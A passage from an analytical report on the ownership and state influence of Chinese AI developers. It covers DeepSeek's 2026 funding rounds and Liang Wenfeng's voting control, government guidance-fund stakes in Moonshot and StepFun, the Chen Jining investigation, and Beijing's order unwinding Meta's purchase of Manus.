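Judging by the register, Liang's 20 billion yuan must have gone in outside the partnership. Tencent's 10 billion bought about a third of the partnership, which implies that it took in about 30 billion, and the outside investors' stakes account for nearly all of that. DoNews reports that before the round Liang raised his direct stake in DeepSeek from 1% to 34% by subscribing to new shares. If the 20 billion paid for those shares, he paid less than a fifth as much per share as the outside investors did. The discount would have come largely at his own expense, because he already owned most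 of the company, but it would still have left him with a larger stake than investing on equal terms would have.

Several Chinese reports put Liang's final stake at 84.29%, which matches his position before he enlarged his direct holding. WireScreen's August figure of 81.6% fits the register after the June round.

虎嗅's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) reports that DeepSeek never officially confirmed the terms. The register confirms who holds shares and through which partnership, but the claims about the lock-up and the national fund's voting rights come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information and Bloomberg.

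### The autumn 2026 round

DeepSeek went back to investors in mid-July. It first sought 50 billion yuan and eventually raised 105.5 billion, at a valuation of 615.5 billion (about $92 billion), according to press reports summarised in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026). One reason was the price of chips. During the four months of fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries, according to 智东西's summary of a report in The Information.

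At 19 million yuan per server, the whole round would buy about 44,000 of these chips:

105.5 billion ÷ 19 million × 8 ≈ 44,400

A B300 has roughly the computing power of two and a half H100s, so the purchase would equal about a tenth of the estimated capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. High-Flyer's fees could pay for the experiments of 2023 and 2024, but not for computing on this scale. Even the largest venture round in Chinese AI leaves DeepSeek behind its American competitors.

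The new shareholders appeared in the register on 17 November. They had invested through a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists all five direct shareholders. The July stakes of Liang and Ningbo Chengen below follow from their registered capital:

| Direct shareholder | July 2026 | November 2026 | Who casts the votes |
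|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Chengen (original partnership) | 60.19% | 49.70% | Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 31.01% | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (autumn investors) | none | 17.27% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengli (June investors) | 8.52% | 7.04% | Liang |
| National AI fund | 0.28% | 0.39% | The fund |

Tencent and CATL again invested most, at about 10 billion yuan each. China Mobile supplied 7.65% of the second partnership's capital, as 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reports. Its look-through stake in DeepSeek is therefore

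7.6522% × 17.2650% = 1.32%

China Telecom supplied 2.87%, which gives it about 0.5% of DeepSeek. Judging by what Tencent paid for its share, China Mobile spent about 8 billion yuan and China Telecom 3 billion. China Mobile's investment in this competitor is more than a fifth of what it planned to spend on computing infrastructure in 2025.

State investors provided about 27% of the autumn money, compared with 2% in June. Besides the two carriers, they included the brokers Citic Securities and CICC, the insurer China Life and the chipmaker SMIC. The partnership stakes linked to these six groups add up to about 4.6% of DeepSeek, and the national fund brings the total to 5%. This total slightly overstates the state's economic interest because several of the companies also have private shareholders. It also leaves out some very small holdings from June, when state banks invested indirectly through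 a national environmental fund, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

The national AI fund also bought more shares. Without a second purchase, the new issue would have diluted its stake from 0.28% to 0.23%, since DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan:

0.28% × (16.45 ÷ 19.92) = 0.23%

The fund's second investment, again about 1 billion yuan, added 0.16 percentage points and raised its stake to 0.39%. That is less than a third of China Mobile's economic interest, but unlike China Mobile's, the fund's stake carries voting rights.

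The reason is the partnerships' legal form. In a Chinese limited partnership, a managing partner runs the business and represents it to outsiders. The limited partners supply money and may inspect the accounts, but they cannot act for the partnership. Hangzhou Chengce, a small company 99% owned by Liang, manages both partnerships. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that Chengce's share of the second partnership's capital fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the investors joined in autumn. But Chengce still casts every vote attached to the partnership's 17.3%.

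Liang's economic interest is much smaller than his voting power. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts it at 67.42%. That is his direct stake plus about 84% of Ningbo Chengen's:

25.60% + (84.13% × 49.70%) = 67.42%

DoNews credited Liang Wenfeng with 100% of the votes after June. He controlled every vote except the national fund's, so he had 99.7% then and has 99.6% now.

Jack Ma controlled Ant in much the same way until 2023, when he gave up the arrangement after two years of pressure on the company. State-owned companies have now put billions of yuan into partnerships that give Liang the same kind of control. At least one state investor stayed out. 杨 reports that its rules forbade it to invest through such a structure, and that DeepSeek did not change the structure for the investor. Others who asked for better terms were told there was nothing to negotiate.

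The carriers have business reasons for accepting a stake without votes. 刘 notes that telecom operators can provide DeepSeek with cloud services and corporate customers. A share in DeepSeek's profits is also a hedge for a company whose own models are behind. Neither carrier has gained a formal say in what DeepSeek trains.

### Is the national AI fund's stake a golden share?

As far as anyone has reported, the national AI fund has only the ordinary votes of a 0.39% shareholder and none of the extra rights of a golden share. Its stake resembles a golden share because the fund is a state body with a very small holding that can vote, while the other investors, including larger ones, gave up their voting rights.

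| Feature | Golden shares at Weibo and ByteDance | National AI fund in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1% | 0.39% |
| Price | 10.7 million and 2 million yuan | About 2 billion yuan in two rounds |
| Buyer | Vehicles linked to the CAC's fund | A fund for investing in the AI industry |
| Company | A subsidiary that holds licences | The main company |
| Board seat | Right to name one of three directors | Undisclosed |
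| Veto | Over some content decisions and, at Weibo, some financings | Undisclosed |

The price is the best evidence that the fund's stake is mainly an investment. In both rounds, the fund paid almost exactly the same price per unit of DeepSeek's capital as the commercial investors. It may still have obtained special terms at no extra charge, but the purchase would make financial sense without them.

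The fund cannot block a resolution with its ordinary votes, because Liang has enough votes to pass any resolution alone. Its advantage over Tencent and China Mobile is that it is a registered shareholder of DeepSeek itself. A direct shareholder can attend meetings, read the minutes, ask to inspect the accounts and challenge an improper resolution in court. Tencent and China Mobile are limited partners, so they have rights against their partnership, which Liang manages.

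Several documents that could change this assessment are not public. DeepSeek's charter or a private agreement might require the fund's consent for certain decisions, such as selling shares to foreigners or moving research abroad. Nobody has reported whether the fund can appoint a director. DoNews writes that investors other than the fund received no board seats, which does not establish that the fund received one. 虎嗅's commentary describes the fund's vote as a channel for decisions about computing power, but it gives no source, and the reports from people close to the deal mention no such limit.

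DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities, one of its new shareholders, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's technology board. It reportedly plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. The prospectus would have to describe how the company is controlled and any special rights investors hold. A listing would also end the five-year lock-up early. On the known terms, the Asia Society's description of DeepSeek as partially state-owned is accurate but gives little information about who runs the company.

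### Official pressure and Huawei's chips

Officials were trying to influence DeepSeek's research well before the state owned any of it. After R1's success in January 2025, the authorities encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, the Financial Times reported that August. DeepSeek tried, and Huawei sent engineers to its offices to help, but they never completed a successful training run, according to the newspaper's sources. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions. The failed attempt and slow data labelling both delayed the model, which had been expected in May.

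Unreliable chips can handle inference, which means running a finished model, more easily than training. Training a large model uses thousands of chips for weeks, and they must exchange results after every step, so a slow connection or one faulty chip can hold up all the others. A finished model can run on a small group of chips, and if one breaks, the operator sends the question to another group.

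China Telecom's training runs on Ascend chips show that the task was possible, but China Telecom had more reason to persist because demonstrating Chinese hardware was a goal in itself. DeepSeek was competing with Alibaba and OpenAI, and each month of repairs set it back. For a developer near the frontier, following official advice to use weaker chips meant a worse model or a later release.

The episode also shows the limits of informal pressure. DeepSeek's managers took the request seriously enough to put a major model at risk, but they returned to Nvidia when the attempt failed, and no official is known to have punished them. Officials could steer DeepSeek this way only as long as complying did not harm the company too much. Beijing's control over imports is a stronger instrument. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the government had conditionally approved DeepSeek's purchase of Nvidia's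 H200 chips, with the NDRC still deciding on the conditions. An official who can approve or refuse a shipment of chips has more influence over a training run than a shareholder with 0.39% of the votes. Officials have also limited foreign travel by some DeepSeek employees, which did not require shares either.

DeepSeek continued to adapt its models to run inference on Chinese hardware. When it released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, Huawei had software ready to run the model on the same day. In December 2026, TechNode reported that DeepSeek had published the code it uses to serve models on Ascend chips, and that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash. Using Ascend chips for inference gives Huawei a demanding customer and frees DeepSeek's Nvidia hardware for training. These developments do not show that DeepSeek now trains its leading models on Huawei's chips.

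### The merger that *AI 2027* imagined

Some forecasters expected much more direct state control by now. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, China's leader decides in mid-2026 that China can no longer ignore the AI race and begins to nationalise AI research. Companies first have to share information. Over the next year the best researchers merge into a collective led by "DeepCent", a fictional company that resembles DeepSeek. The state builds a guarded data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, sends it more than 80% of new chips and gives the collective almost half of China's AI computing power.

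The scenario starts with China holding about 12% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent about six months behind the American leader. Both numbers are close to the estimates for late 2026.

The scenario's political predictions have not come true. In the summer when DeepCent was supposed to start absorbing its rivals, DeepSeek was selling non-voting stakes on its founder's terms. Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun remain separate companies that compete for customers, chips and staff. No public order requires them to share their research or computers. The scenario allowed a year for the full merger, so it has until mid-2027, and the companies could be exchanging information secretly. But several of them have completed or planned stock listings, which make a merger seem less likely because each listing brings in new shareholders whom the state would have to compensate or override.

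The autumn funding round is the closest thing to consolidation, because Tencent, two state carriers, phone makers, chip companies and state financial institutions now have an interest in DeepSeek's success. They invested money but did not hand over their models, and Tencent and both carriers still train their own.

The case for a merger rests mainly on computing power. China has far less of it than the United States and divides it among many developers, each of which uses part of its share to repeat the others' experiments. If a laboratory with a tenth of the country's AI chips were given half of them, its largest training run could be five times as big. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used in the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so the laboratory would gain roughly a year's growth, more than China's present lag. A single project could also guard its secrets better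 and bring the strongest researchers together. China has a precedent in the state programme that produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite in the 1960s and 1970s.

Much of that gain would be hard to realise. The chips are in different cities and come from different makers, and combining Huawei and Nvidia chips in one training run is extremely difficult. Many are also being used to serve customers, who would lose their service if the chips were diverted. Private investors supplied about four-fifths of the money in DeepSeek's two rounds, and if nationalisation scared them away, the state would have to replace that money.

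Separate companies also give China several chances to find a good idea, which is useful because the leadership cannot reliably pick the winner beforehand. In 2022 a planner choosing one organisation to lead Chinese AI would probably have picked Baidu, Alibaba or the Beijing Academy rather than the Hangzhou hedge fund behind DeepSeek. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, which China Telecom used in Xing 4. China therefore already gets much of the shared knowledge that a merger is meant to provide, without having to manage the researchers or persuade founders like Liang to work for someone else.

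If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not racing to build human-level AI, they have little reason to sacrifice a competitive industry for one enormous training run. Liang does want to build human-level AI, and Jiang reports that he repeatedly told investors so, but the state is not known to have instructed him to.

For now, the argument for keeping the rivals separate is stronger, and it is consistent with what officials have done. It would weaken if the American lead kept growing as it did in the autumn of 2026 and the size of training runs were clearly the cause. Even then, the state could direct chips to one or two favoured companies, which would be cheaper and easier to reverse than a merger.

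## Moonshot and StepFun: government money that arrives through funds

When DeepSeek raised money in June 2026, Liang's team insisted on knowing who was behind each investing fund. A fund's name doesn't always reveal its investors. None of the 13 shareholders listed by Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is a government body, but government bodies own almost a fifth of the registered company through funds. StepFun, which supplies models to phone makers, took money more openly from its home city, Shanghai. It reportedly halted its Hong Kong listing after investigators opened a case against Shanghai's most senior official.

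### How a government guidance fund works

A government guidance fund uses public money to draw other capital into industries the state favours. China has set up more than 2,100 of them, with a combined fundraising target of over 11 trillion yuan, according to IANS's *China tightens oversight of over $3 trillion private fund sector* (2026), which summarises an analysis by CNBC. Many of the funds raise less than their target.

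The money typically moves in four steps:

1. A public body, such as a city's finance bureau, commits money to the guidance fund.
2. A state-owned investment company runs the guidance fund. It can buy shares in companies directly, but it often commits the money to venture funds run by other managers.
3. Each venture manager raises the rest from insurers, companies and other cities' guidance funds. The venture fund is usually a limited partnership, like the ones DeepSeek's investors joined.
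4. The manager buys shares in start-ups and votes them. When the fund sells the shares, its investors get their capital back and divide the profit with the manager, who commonly keeps a fifth.

Shanghai has a science and technology fund of funds, a guidance fund that invests in other funds, created on the instructions of the city's Party committee and government. Its third phase closed at 6.15 billion yuan in 2026, bringing the total under management to more than 20 billion, according to PEdaily's *首发| 三期终关60亿，上海科创基金爆发* (2026).

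Cities often set a reinvestment rule, which requires the fund's manager to invest a multiple of the city's contribution in local companies. If a city puts in 200 million yuan and sets the ratio at 1.5, the manager has to invest 300 million there. Few cities have enough promising start-ups for this, so managers may ask a company from elsewhere to open a local subsidiary. Zhipu has subsidiaries in the cities that invested in it, which fits this pattern.

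In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to create funds to lure companies, and encouraged them to lower or abolish reinvestment ratios. Local governments kept competing for companies. IANS describes cities offering technology companies generous funding after the property slump cut the cities' revenue, and officials choosing investments without a professional investor's expertise. By June 2026 the State Council had issued further guidelines on supervising these funds.

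Another common condition is a buy-back clause, which lets an investor demand its money back with interest if the company misses a target, such as listing on a stock exchange by a certain date. An investor who put in 100 million yuan at 8% simple interest could claim 140 million after five years. Chinese courts generally will not make a company pay until it has formally reduced its capital, a procedure that protects its other creditors. Investors therefore often ask the founder to guarantee the payment personally.

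The Financial Times, citing the Shanghai law firm Lifeng Partners, reported in 2024 that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contained buy-back clauses. Private investors use these clauses too, but managers of public money have an extra reason to enforce them, because their superiors may hold them responsible for losing state assets. A founder who cannot pay may be put on a court blacklist that bars debtors from flights and high-speed trains. The clauses therefore make public funds less patient investors than they appear, and give founders a reason to list early.

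### Eighteen government bodies behind Moonshot's register

The largest shareholder on the register of Moonshot's Beijing operating company is its founder, Yang Zhilin, with 51.8%. An investment partnership described as a growth fund has 11.8% and a technology-innovation fund has 4.0%. Tencent holds its shares through an investment vehicle, and the other nine shareholders are individuals and partnerships. WireScreen followed each of them back to its owners and found more than thirty, including 18 government bodies with a combined look-through stake of 18.1%:

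| Government body | Look-through stake |
|---|---|
| National Council for Social Security Fund | 7.4% |
| Shenzhen finance bureau | 2.7% |
| SASAC | 1.3% |
| City of Yangzhou | 1.0% |
| Shanghai's state-asset commission | 0.8% |
| Thirteen other provincial, city and district bodies | 4.9% |
| Total | 18.1% |

The two funds named above together own 15.8%. Even if all their money came from governments, at least 2.3 percentage points of the total must have come through other shareholders.

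An example with invented numbers shows the calculation when a stake passes through two funds. Suppose a city's finance bureau puts 600 million yuan into a guidance fund of 1 billion, which gives it 60%. The guidance fund commits 400 million to a venture fund of 2 billion, or 20%. The venture fund then buys 10% of a start-up. The bureau's look-through stake is

60% × 20% × 10% = 1.2%

If someone bought the whole start-up for 10 billion yuan, the bureau would receive 120 million, before the managers took their fees and share of the profit. If the bureau has also invested through a second fund, the analyst calculates its share through that fund separately and adds the two.

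The bureau has no votes in the start-up, because the venture fund's manager votes all of the fund's shares. The guidance fund may get a seat on a committee that reviews the manager's conflicts of interest, but the bureau is one layer further removed. Even if the state wholly owned every layer above the venture fund, a private manager would still vote the shares.

A city has some informal influence, because a manager who hopes to raise the next fund from it has a reason to listen to its officials. But the manager also answers to other investors, and a manager with 10% of the votes could not impose the city's wishes on a founder with a majority. At Moonshot, the 18 bodies would have to persuade several managers to act together, and Yang could still outvote them on ordinary decisions.

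A coordinated state plan is also less likely because the largest public investor, the National Council for Social Security Fund, manages a national pension reserve and invests to earn a return. The council has about two-fifths of the 18.1% and also owns part of Zhipu through a private venture firm. Yangzhou, a city in Jiangsu province, has no obvious connection with a Beijing model developer and may simply have invested in a fund whose manager liked Moonshot.

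A more inclusive figure than 18.1% is possible. WireScreen separately records 4.5% for state enterprises, 3.6% for guidance funds and 1.8% for state-linked insurers. It warns against adding the first two, presumably because the categories could overlap. Any total for "the state" also depends on whether a pension fund, a city and an insurer are counted in the same category.

The Beijing company's shareholder register may also not reflect ownership of Moonshot as a whole. Alibaba's stake in Moonshot has never been confirmed, and press estimates range from the mid-teens to 36%. Yang and the two funds hold all but 32.4% of the Beijing company, and Tencent and nine others share that remainder, so a 36% stake cannot be on the same register. Alibaba probably invested in the offshore parent, where the proportions may be quite different.

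Caixin (2026) reports that the offshore parent controls the Beijing company by contract. If so, most of the profits may also go offshore, as they do at Weibo. The 18.1% is therefore good evidence that public money reached Moonshot, but weak evidence of how much of the group's value the public owns.

Moonshot has had little trouble finding money elsewhere. DoNews reported that it had just completed a $2 billion round in June 2026, had more than 10 billion yuan in cash and was dismantling its offshore structure but was in no hurry to list. A lack of funds therefore probably did not cause its reported shortage of computing power in the autumn.

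### StepFun and the city of Shanghai

Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice president, founded StepFun in Shanghai in April 2023. According to Huxiu, he had given Microsoft a ten-page proposal to build its own large model, but Microsoft turned it down and kept backing OpenAI. StepFun's first staff worked in a shared WeWork office, but the company soon had its own computing facility. One engineer recalled that at his previous employer, a large internet company, getting a few thousand chips for a single project could take months of negotiation.

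Shanghai's main state investor, Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, had backed StepFun by December 2024, as had Tencent and the venture firms Qiming and 5Y Capital, according to KrASIA. In January 2026 StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan ($717 million), more than either Zhipu or MiniMax had raised by listing in Hong Kong the same month, according to Caixin's *StepFun Raises $717 Million, Outpacing Newly Listed AI Rivals* (2026).

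Six of the seven new investors listed by TechNode (2026) have the state behind them:

| New investor, January 2026 | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| SSCI's Leading Fund | City of Shanghai |
| Pudong Venture Capital | Pudong district, Shanghai |
| Xuhui Capital | Xuhui district, Shanghai |
| Wuxi Liangxi Fund | Liangxi district, Wuxi |
| Xiamen ITG Group | City of Xiamen |
| China Life Private Equity | State-owned insurer |
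| Huaqin Technology | Private electronics manufacturer |

StepFun did not publish how much each of them paid, and its existing private shareholders also added money, so it is unclear whether the state supplied most of the round. SSCI invested through a wholly owned platform, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's LLM unicorn StepFun bags $720m in Series B+ round*. Unlike the finance bureaus behind Moonshot, the city therefore controlled the investment vehicle.

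The city and the company describe their plans in almost the same words. StepFun calls its strategy "AI + terminal", meaning it builds models into phones, cars and other devices. *StepFun Secures Record 5-Billion-Yuan Funding, Appoints New Chairman* (Zhu, 2026), a local news report, presents this as Shanghai's own strategy, which the investment would accelerate. The similar wording does not show that officials chose the company's direction, because StepFun also had commercial reasons for it. Its chatbot had failed to attract many users, with about 506,000 a month in June 2026, whereas the company says that phone makers including Oppo, Honor and ZTE have installed its models on more than 42 million phones.

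On the day it announced the round, StepFun named a new chairman, Yin Qi, who co-founded the facial-recognition company Megvii. Yin already chaired Qianli Technology, a smart-driving company backed by the carmaker Geely. *Chinese AI Firm Stepfun Raises USD719 Mln for Model Development* (Lv, 2026) reports that he was to bring StepFun and Qianli closer together. Qianli's controlling shareholder is a fund financed partly by state investors from Chongqing, which gives StepFun an indirect connection to a second city. Jiang still runs research and daily operations, while Yin handles strategy, fundraising and the devices business.

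Shanghai's money was important in January but was a much smaller part of the year's total. In May StepFun raised almost $2.5 billion more, mainly from electronics companies such as Huaqin, Longcheer, OmniVision and ZTE. Hong Kong Investment Corporation, owned by the Hong Kong government, also took part. The two rounds brought in more than 20 billion yuan, according to iFeng's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). Even if Shanghai had supplied the whole January round, it would have provided no more than about a quarter of that total.

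StepFun needs the money because its sales are small. It had revenue of nearly 500 million yuan in 2025 and expected about 1.2 billion in 2026. In October it began selling its own phone for 3,999 yuan, so it now has to pay for hardware development, sales and repairs as well as model training. Its Step-2 model ranked fifth in the world on the LiveBench test in November 2024. Two years later StepFun was behind MiniMax, which had China's highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index.

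### Giving up the offshore parent

StepFun had to change its legal structure before it could list. In March 2026 the securities regulator said it had told some companies with offshore parents to unwind that structure, according to *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. There was no general ban, but companies that kept the structure were unlikely to be approved. Caixin (2026) counted 470 filings for overseas listings under rules introduced about three years earlier, of which only 28 (6%) came from companies controlled through contracts. The regulator approved only one such company between January and mid-April 2026.

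To unwind an offshore structure, a company usually cancels the control contracts and either moves the offshore investors' shares into the mainland company or buys those investors out. StepFun completed the change in late April, becoming a joint-stock company, the legal form that can sell shares to the public. Its registered capital rose by 135%. It could then apply to list the mainland company itself in Hong Kong.

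The last pre-conversion register that WireScreen obtained shows a 99% holding, apparently the founder's. Tencent and other investors had financed StepFun for years, but probably through the offshore parent. The new register should show the Shanghai funds' stakes alongside everyone else's, but WireScreen was still waiting for it in August.

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that StepFun was about to apply for a listing and that its main investors had proposed a valuation of up to $12 billion.

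### The investigation of Chen Jining

On 24 November 2026 China's anti-corruption authorities announced that they were investigating Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, for suspected serious violations of discipline and law. Soon afterwards StepFun and Infinigence AI, which provides computing power to AI developers, suspended their plans to list in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao relayed the Reuters report in *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* (2026).

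No one has established wrongdoing by StepFun, and there are no known public accusations against the company. Chen is under investigation and has not been convicted.

The sources said the securities regulator was reviewing technology investments connected with Chen, including those of the Shanghai Future Industry Fund, a $2.2 billion guidance fund under SSCI. Both StepFun and Infinigence had received money from SSCI, but the report does not show that the Future Industry Fund invested in StepFun. In August SSCI managed 41 funds with more than 300 billion yuan, and it had also backed the chip designers Biren and MetaX.

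Chen had been president of Tsinghua University before he took over in Shanghai in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Local investors called him "Principal Chen" because he helped start-ups founded by Tsinghua graduates. Yin, StepFun's chairman, is one of those graduates. According to one source, almost every AI company in Shanghai had sought Chen's support, hoping to be introduced to investors or to show its technology at an industry event.

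Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics told Reuters that this is an unavoidable risk of doing business in China, because investigators look at every major project a disgraced official took part in. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued more broadly that when leading founders, investors and politicians come from the same academic and professional circles, money may go to people with the right connections. She also said such a network becomes fragile when one important political link breaks.

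StepFun's dependence on Shanghai was therefore more political than financial. It had raised most of its 2026 money elsewhere, but it still had a well-known connection to the city's leadership and needed the regulator's consent to list. Moonshot has 18 public investors, most of which hold less than 1%, so trouble in one city would be less likely to stop its plans than StepFun's, although Shanghai's state-asset commission is among the 18.

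The suspension need not cause an immediate cash shortage, because StepFun closed its $2.5 billion round only six months earlier. A long delay would be more serious. If investors have buy-back rights tied to a listing date, they could ask for their money back. Early employees accepted lower salaries in return for share options, which are hard to turn into cash until the company lists. StepFun is already in court with former employees over the price at which it can buy back their options.

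### How much venture money comes from the state

According to Chen's figures, from the data company Zerone, the state's share of the capital committed to Chinese private equity passed 90% in 2025. The private share fell from about 21% in 2021 to less than 10%. This decline is a poor result for guidance funds if their purpose is to attract private capital.

The figure covers money that investors promise to funds, so it does not mean that the state owns 90% of Chinese start-ups. Founders keep large stakes, companies such as Tencent often invest directly, and fund managers may take years to invest the money they are promised. DeepSeek is an extreme example, with state investors holding only about 5% of it, including the national AI fund's small voting stake.

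Investment in Chinese AI had also fallen from its 2021 peak of $23.3 billion and levelled off at $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, according to PitchBook data reported by Fortune (2026). The median deal grew from $4 million in 2020 to $7.4 million in 2026. Those figures date from May, before DeepSeek raised about twice a normal year's total in two rounds. The state's share has grown partly because private and foreign investors left, so public investment has grown less than that share suggests.

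### Is the state a good venture investor?

Two groups of economists have studied this question with different methods and reached different conclusions. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) asked in *Investing with the Government* whether people in the industry want the state as a partner. Working with a company that serves China's venture and private-equity market, they surveyed both the investors who supply capital and the firms that manage it. The participants together managed nearly $1 trillion.

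Each participant rated invented profiles of possible partners. The researchers randomized the details, including whether a partner had government ties, so that these ties would not be correlated with size or experience, as they often are in real life. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers used their ratings to match them with real partners.

The average management firm disliked investors with government ties. The dislike was strongest among the best-performing firms and absent among government-owned ones. Follow-up surveys suggested that the main reason was political interference in decisions. The result suggests that public money tends to end up with weaker managers, since the best ones can raise money elsewhere. Some managers must see advantages in having an official as a partner, but on average the drawbacks were greater.

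In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) assembled data on investments by government and private venture funds from 2000 to 2023. Government funds put $184 billion into about 9,600 AI companies over that period, and spread their money over more of the country than private funds did. They also chose companies that looked weaker at the time of investment, by measures such as how much software the companies had produced, but these companies then improved relative to those that private funds had chosen.

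Private funds also tended to follow government funds into the same companies. The effect was strongest when a weak-looking company had received direct investment from its home-town government. One interpretation is that local officials know things about nearby companies that distant investors do not, so their investment points private funds to promising companies they would otherwise miss.

The main disagreement is about what a government investor adds. Colonnelli and colleagues emphasise interference, which drives away the most capable managers, while Beraja and colleagues emphasise information and reach. Both could be right, because the first study covers relations between investors and fund managers, and the second covers the companies that receive the money. A city government might be an unpleasant partner for a leading venture firm and still help a neglected local company.

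The improvement Beraja and colleagues found does not prove that officials choose companies well. A company that starts with little software can grow quickly in percentage terms, and a government that owns shares in a company may also send it contracts and data. Three of the same economists earlier found that Chinese facial-recognition companies produced more commercial software after winning police contracts that gave them access to more data. Private funds might also follow a government investment because they expect officials to favour the company, whatever its technology is worth.

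Neither Moonshot nor StepFun closely resembles the neglected companies in the second study. Both had well-known founders and leading private investors, so they probably did not need a city to vouch for them. The experiment may be more relevant to what happens next. In it, the best managers were the most reluctant to take government money. But private investors now supply less than a tenth of new commitments, so few managers can do without government money.

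## Manus: how the state controls AI companies without owning shares

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out long tasks without supervision. The company had no known state shareholder and its parent was in Singapore when the American company Meta bought it in December 2025. Four months later, Chinese officials used a security review to order Meta to give it up. They had already stopped two of the founders from leaving China. In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again. Chinese officials have several other powers over AI companies that don't require owning shares.

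### From Beijing to Singapore, Meta and back

Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, founded Manus in China. Their agent became known in early 2025 because it could browse websites, write code and handle files by itself. That April the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment. According to an AI-generated digest published with Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), the company was worth $500 million at the time of the investment.

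Washington had restricted American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025, so a company with an American investor had a reason to leave China. Manus moved to Singapore in July 2025. Trivium China's *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026) mentions American pressure and reports that the company took its team and intellectual property with it.

Meta paid about $2 billion for Manus, four times its April valuation, and completed the purchase in late December. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to AP's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Those terms may have reassured the US government, but to the Chinese government they meant that a successful Chinese start-up was leaving China permanently.

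On 8 January 2026, He Yadong, a commerce ministry spokesperson, announced that the ministry and other departments would examine whether the deal complied with the laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. In March the NDRC summoned Xiao and Ji from Singapore and questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules. Officials then told them they could not leave the country, an order known as an exit ban, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

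In a one-line statement on 27 April, the NDRC prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required everyone involved to withdraw.

The separation took more than three months. On 11 August Manus announced that it would resume independent operations and delete data that some users had generated since 29 December 2025. It attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in places it didn't name. AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) adds that Tencent had been negotiating to become the largest shareholder. The founding team was running the company again by early September, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

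In October Manus raised more than $500 million, over six times what it raised in the Benchmark round. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that the company was also reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily. Manus now focuses on personal assistants, which Meta is also developing.

### How a review of foreign investment reached a Singapore company

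The order came from the NDRC office that runs China's security review of foreign investment. Trivium compares the office to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases of American companies. Under measures in force since January 2021, the office can review investments that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" in China. If it prohibits a deal that has already closed, the parties must sell the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal. The Foreign Investment Law makes the office's decisions final, so the parties cannot appeal to a Chinese court.

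Meta had bought a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte, so officials needed some link to China. One possible link is the Beijing companies from which Manus grew. If the Singapore parent still owned any of them, Meta had indirectly acquired a Chinese business. That argument would be weaker if the team and technology had already left those companies.

Officials could also have objected to the move to Singapore itself. China requires a licence to export certain technologies, and the commerce ministry mentioned export controls in January. Zhan Kai, a lawyer quoted in Caixin's digest, thought moving the code might have triggered those controls. Manus had no foundation model of its own, but it had developed technology for interpreting requests, planning, using tools and remembering earlier work. However, the NDRC prohibited a foreign investment and did not announce a violation of export law.

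The NDRC did not say which argument it had used. It referred only to Chinese laws and regulations, gave no reason and did not name Meta. Trivium noted that it was still unknown what the basis for jurisdiction was or what officials could do if Meta ignored them.

Hao Qian of the China University of Political Science and Law and colleagues have since described a gap in the law. They wrote in Legal Daily's *优化我国域外并购监管体系* (2026) that the security review covers only foreign investors' investments inside China. Their main example of the gap was the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison's sale of its ports. They added that China's antitrust law does apply to deals abroad, but it is unclear whether antitrust officials may consider national security. On this view, the Manus order was lawful only if Meta's purchase included an investment in China.

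Meta said the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution". By the next day it was reportedly preparing to undo the deal. The exit bans probably mattered more than the legal argument, because much of what Meta had bought was the founders' knowledge, and the founders could not leave China. Meta also had Chinese business to lose. Although its apps are blocked in China, Chinese companies advertising to foreign customers brought in about a tenth of its revenue in 2024.

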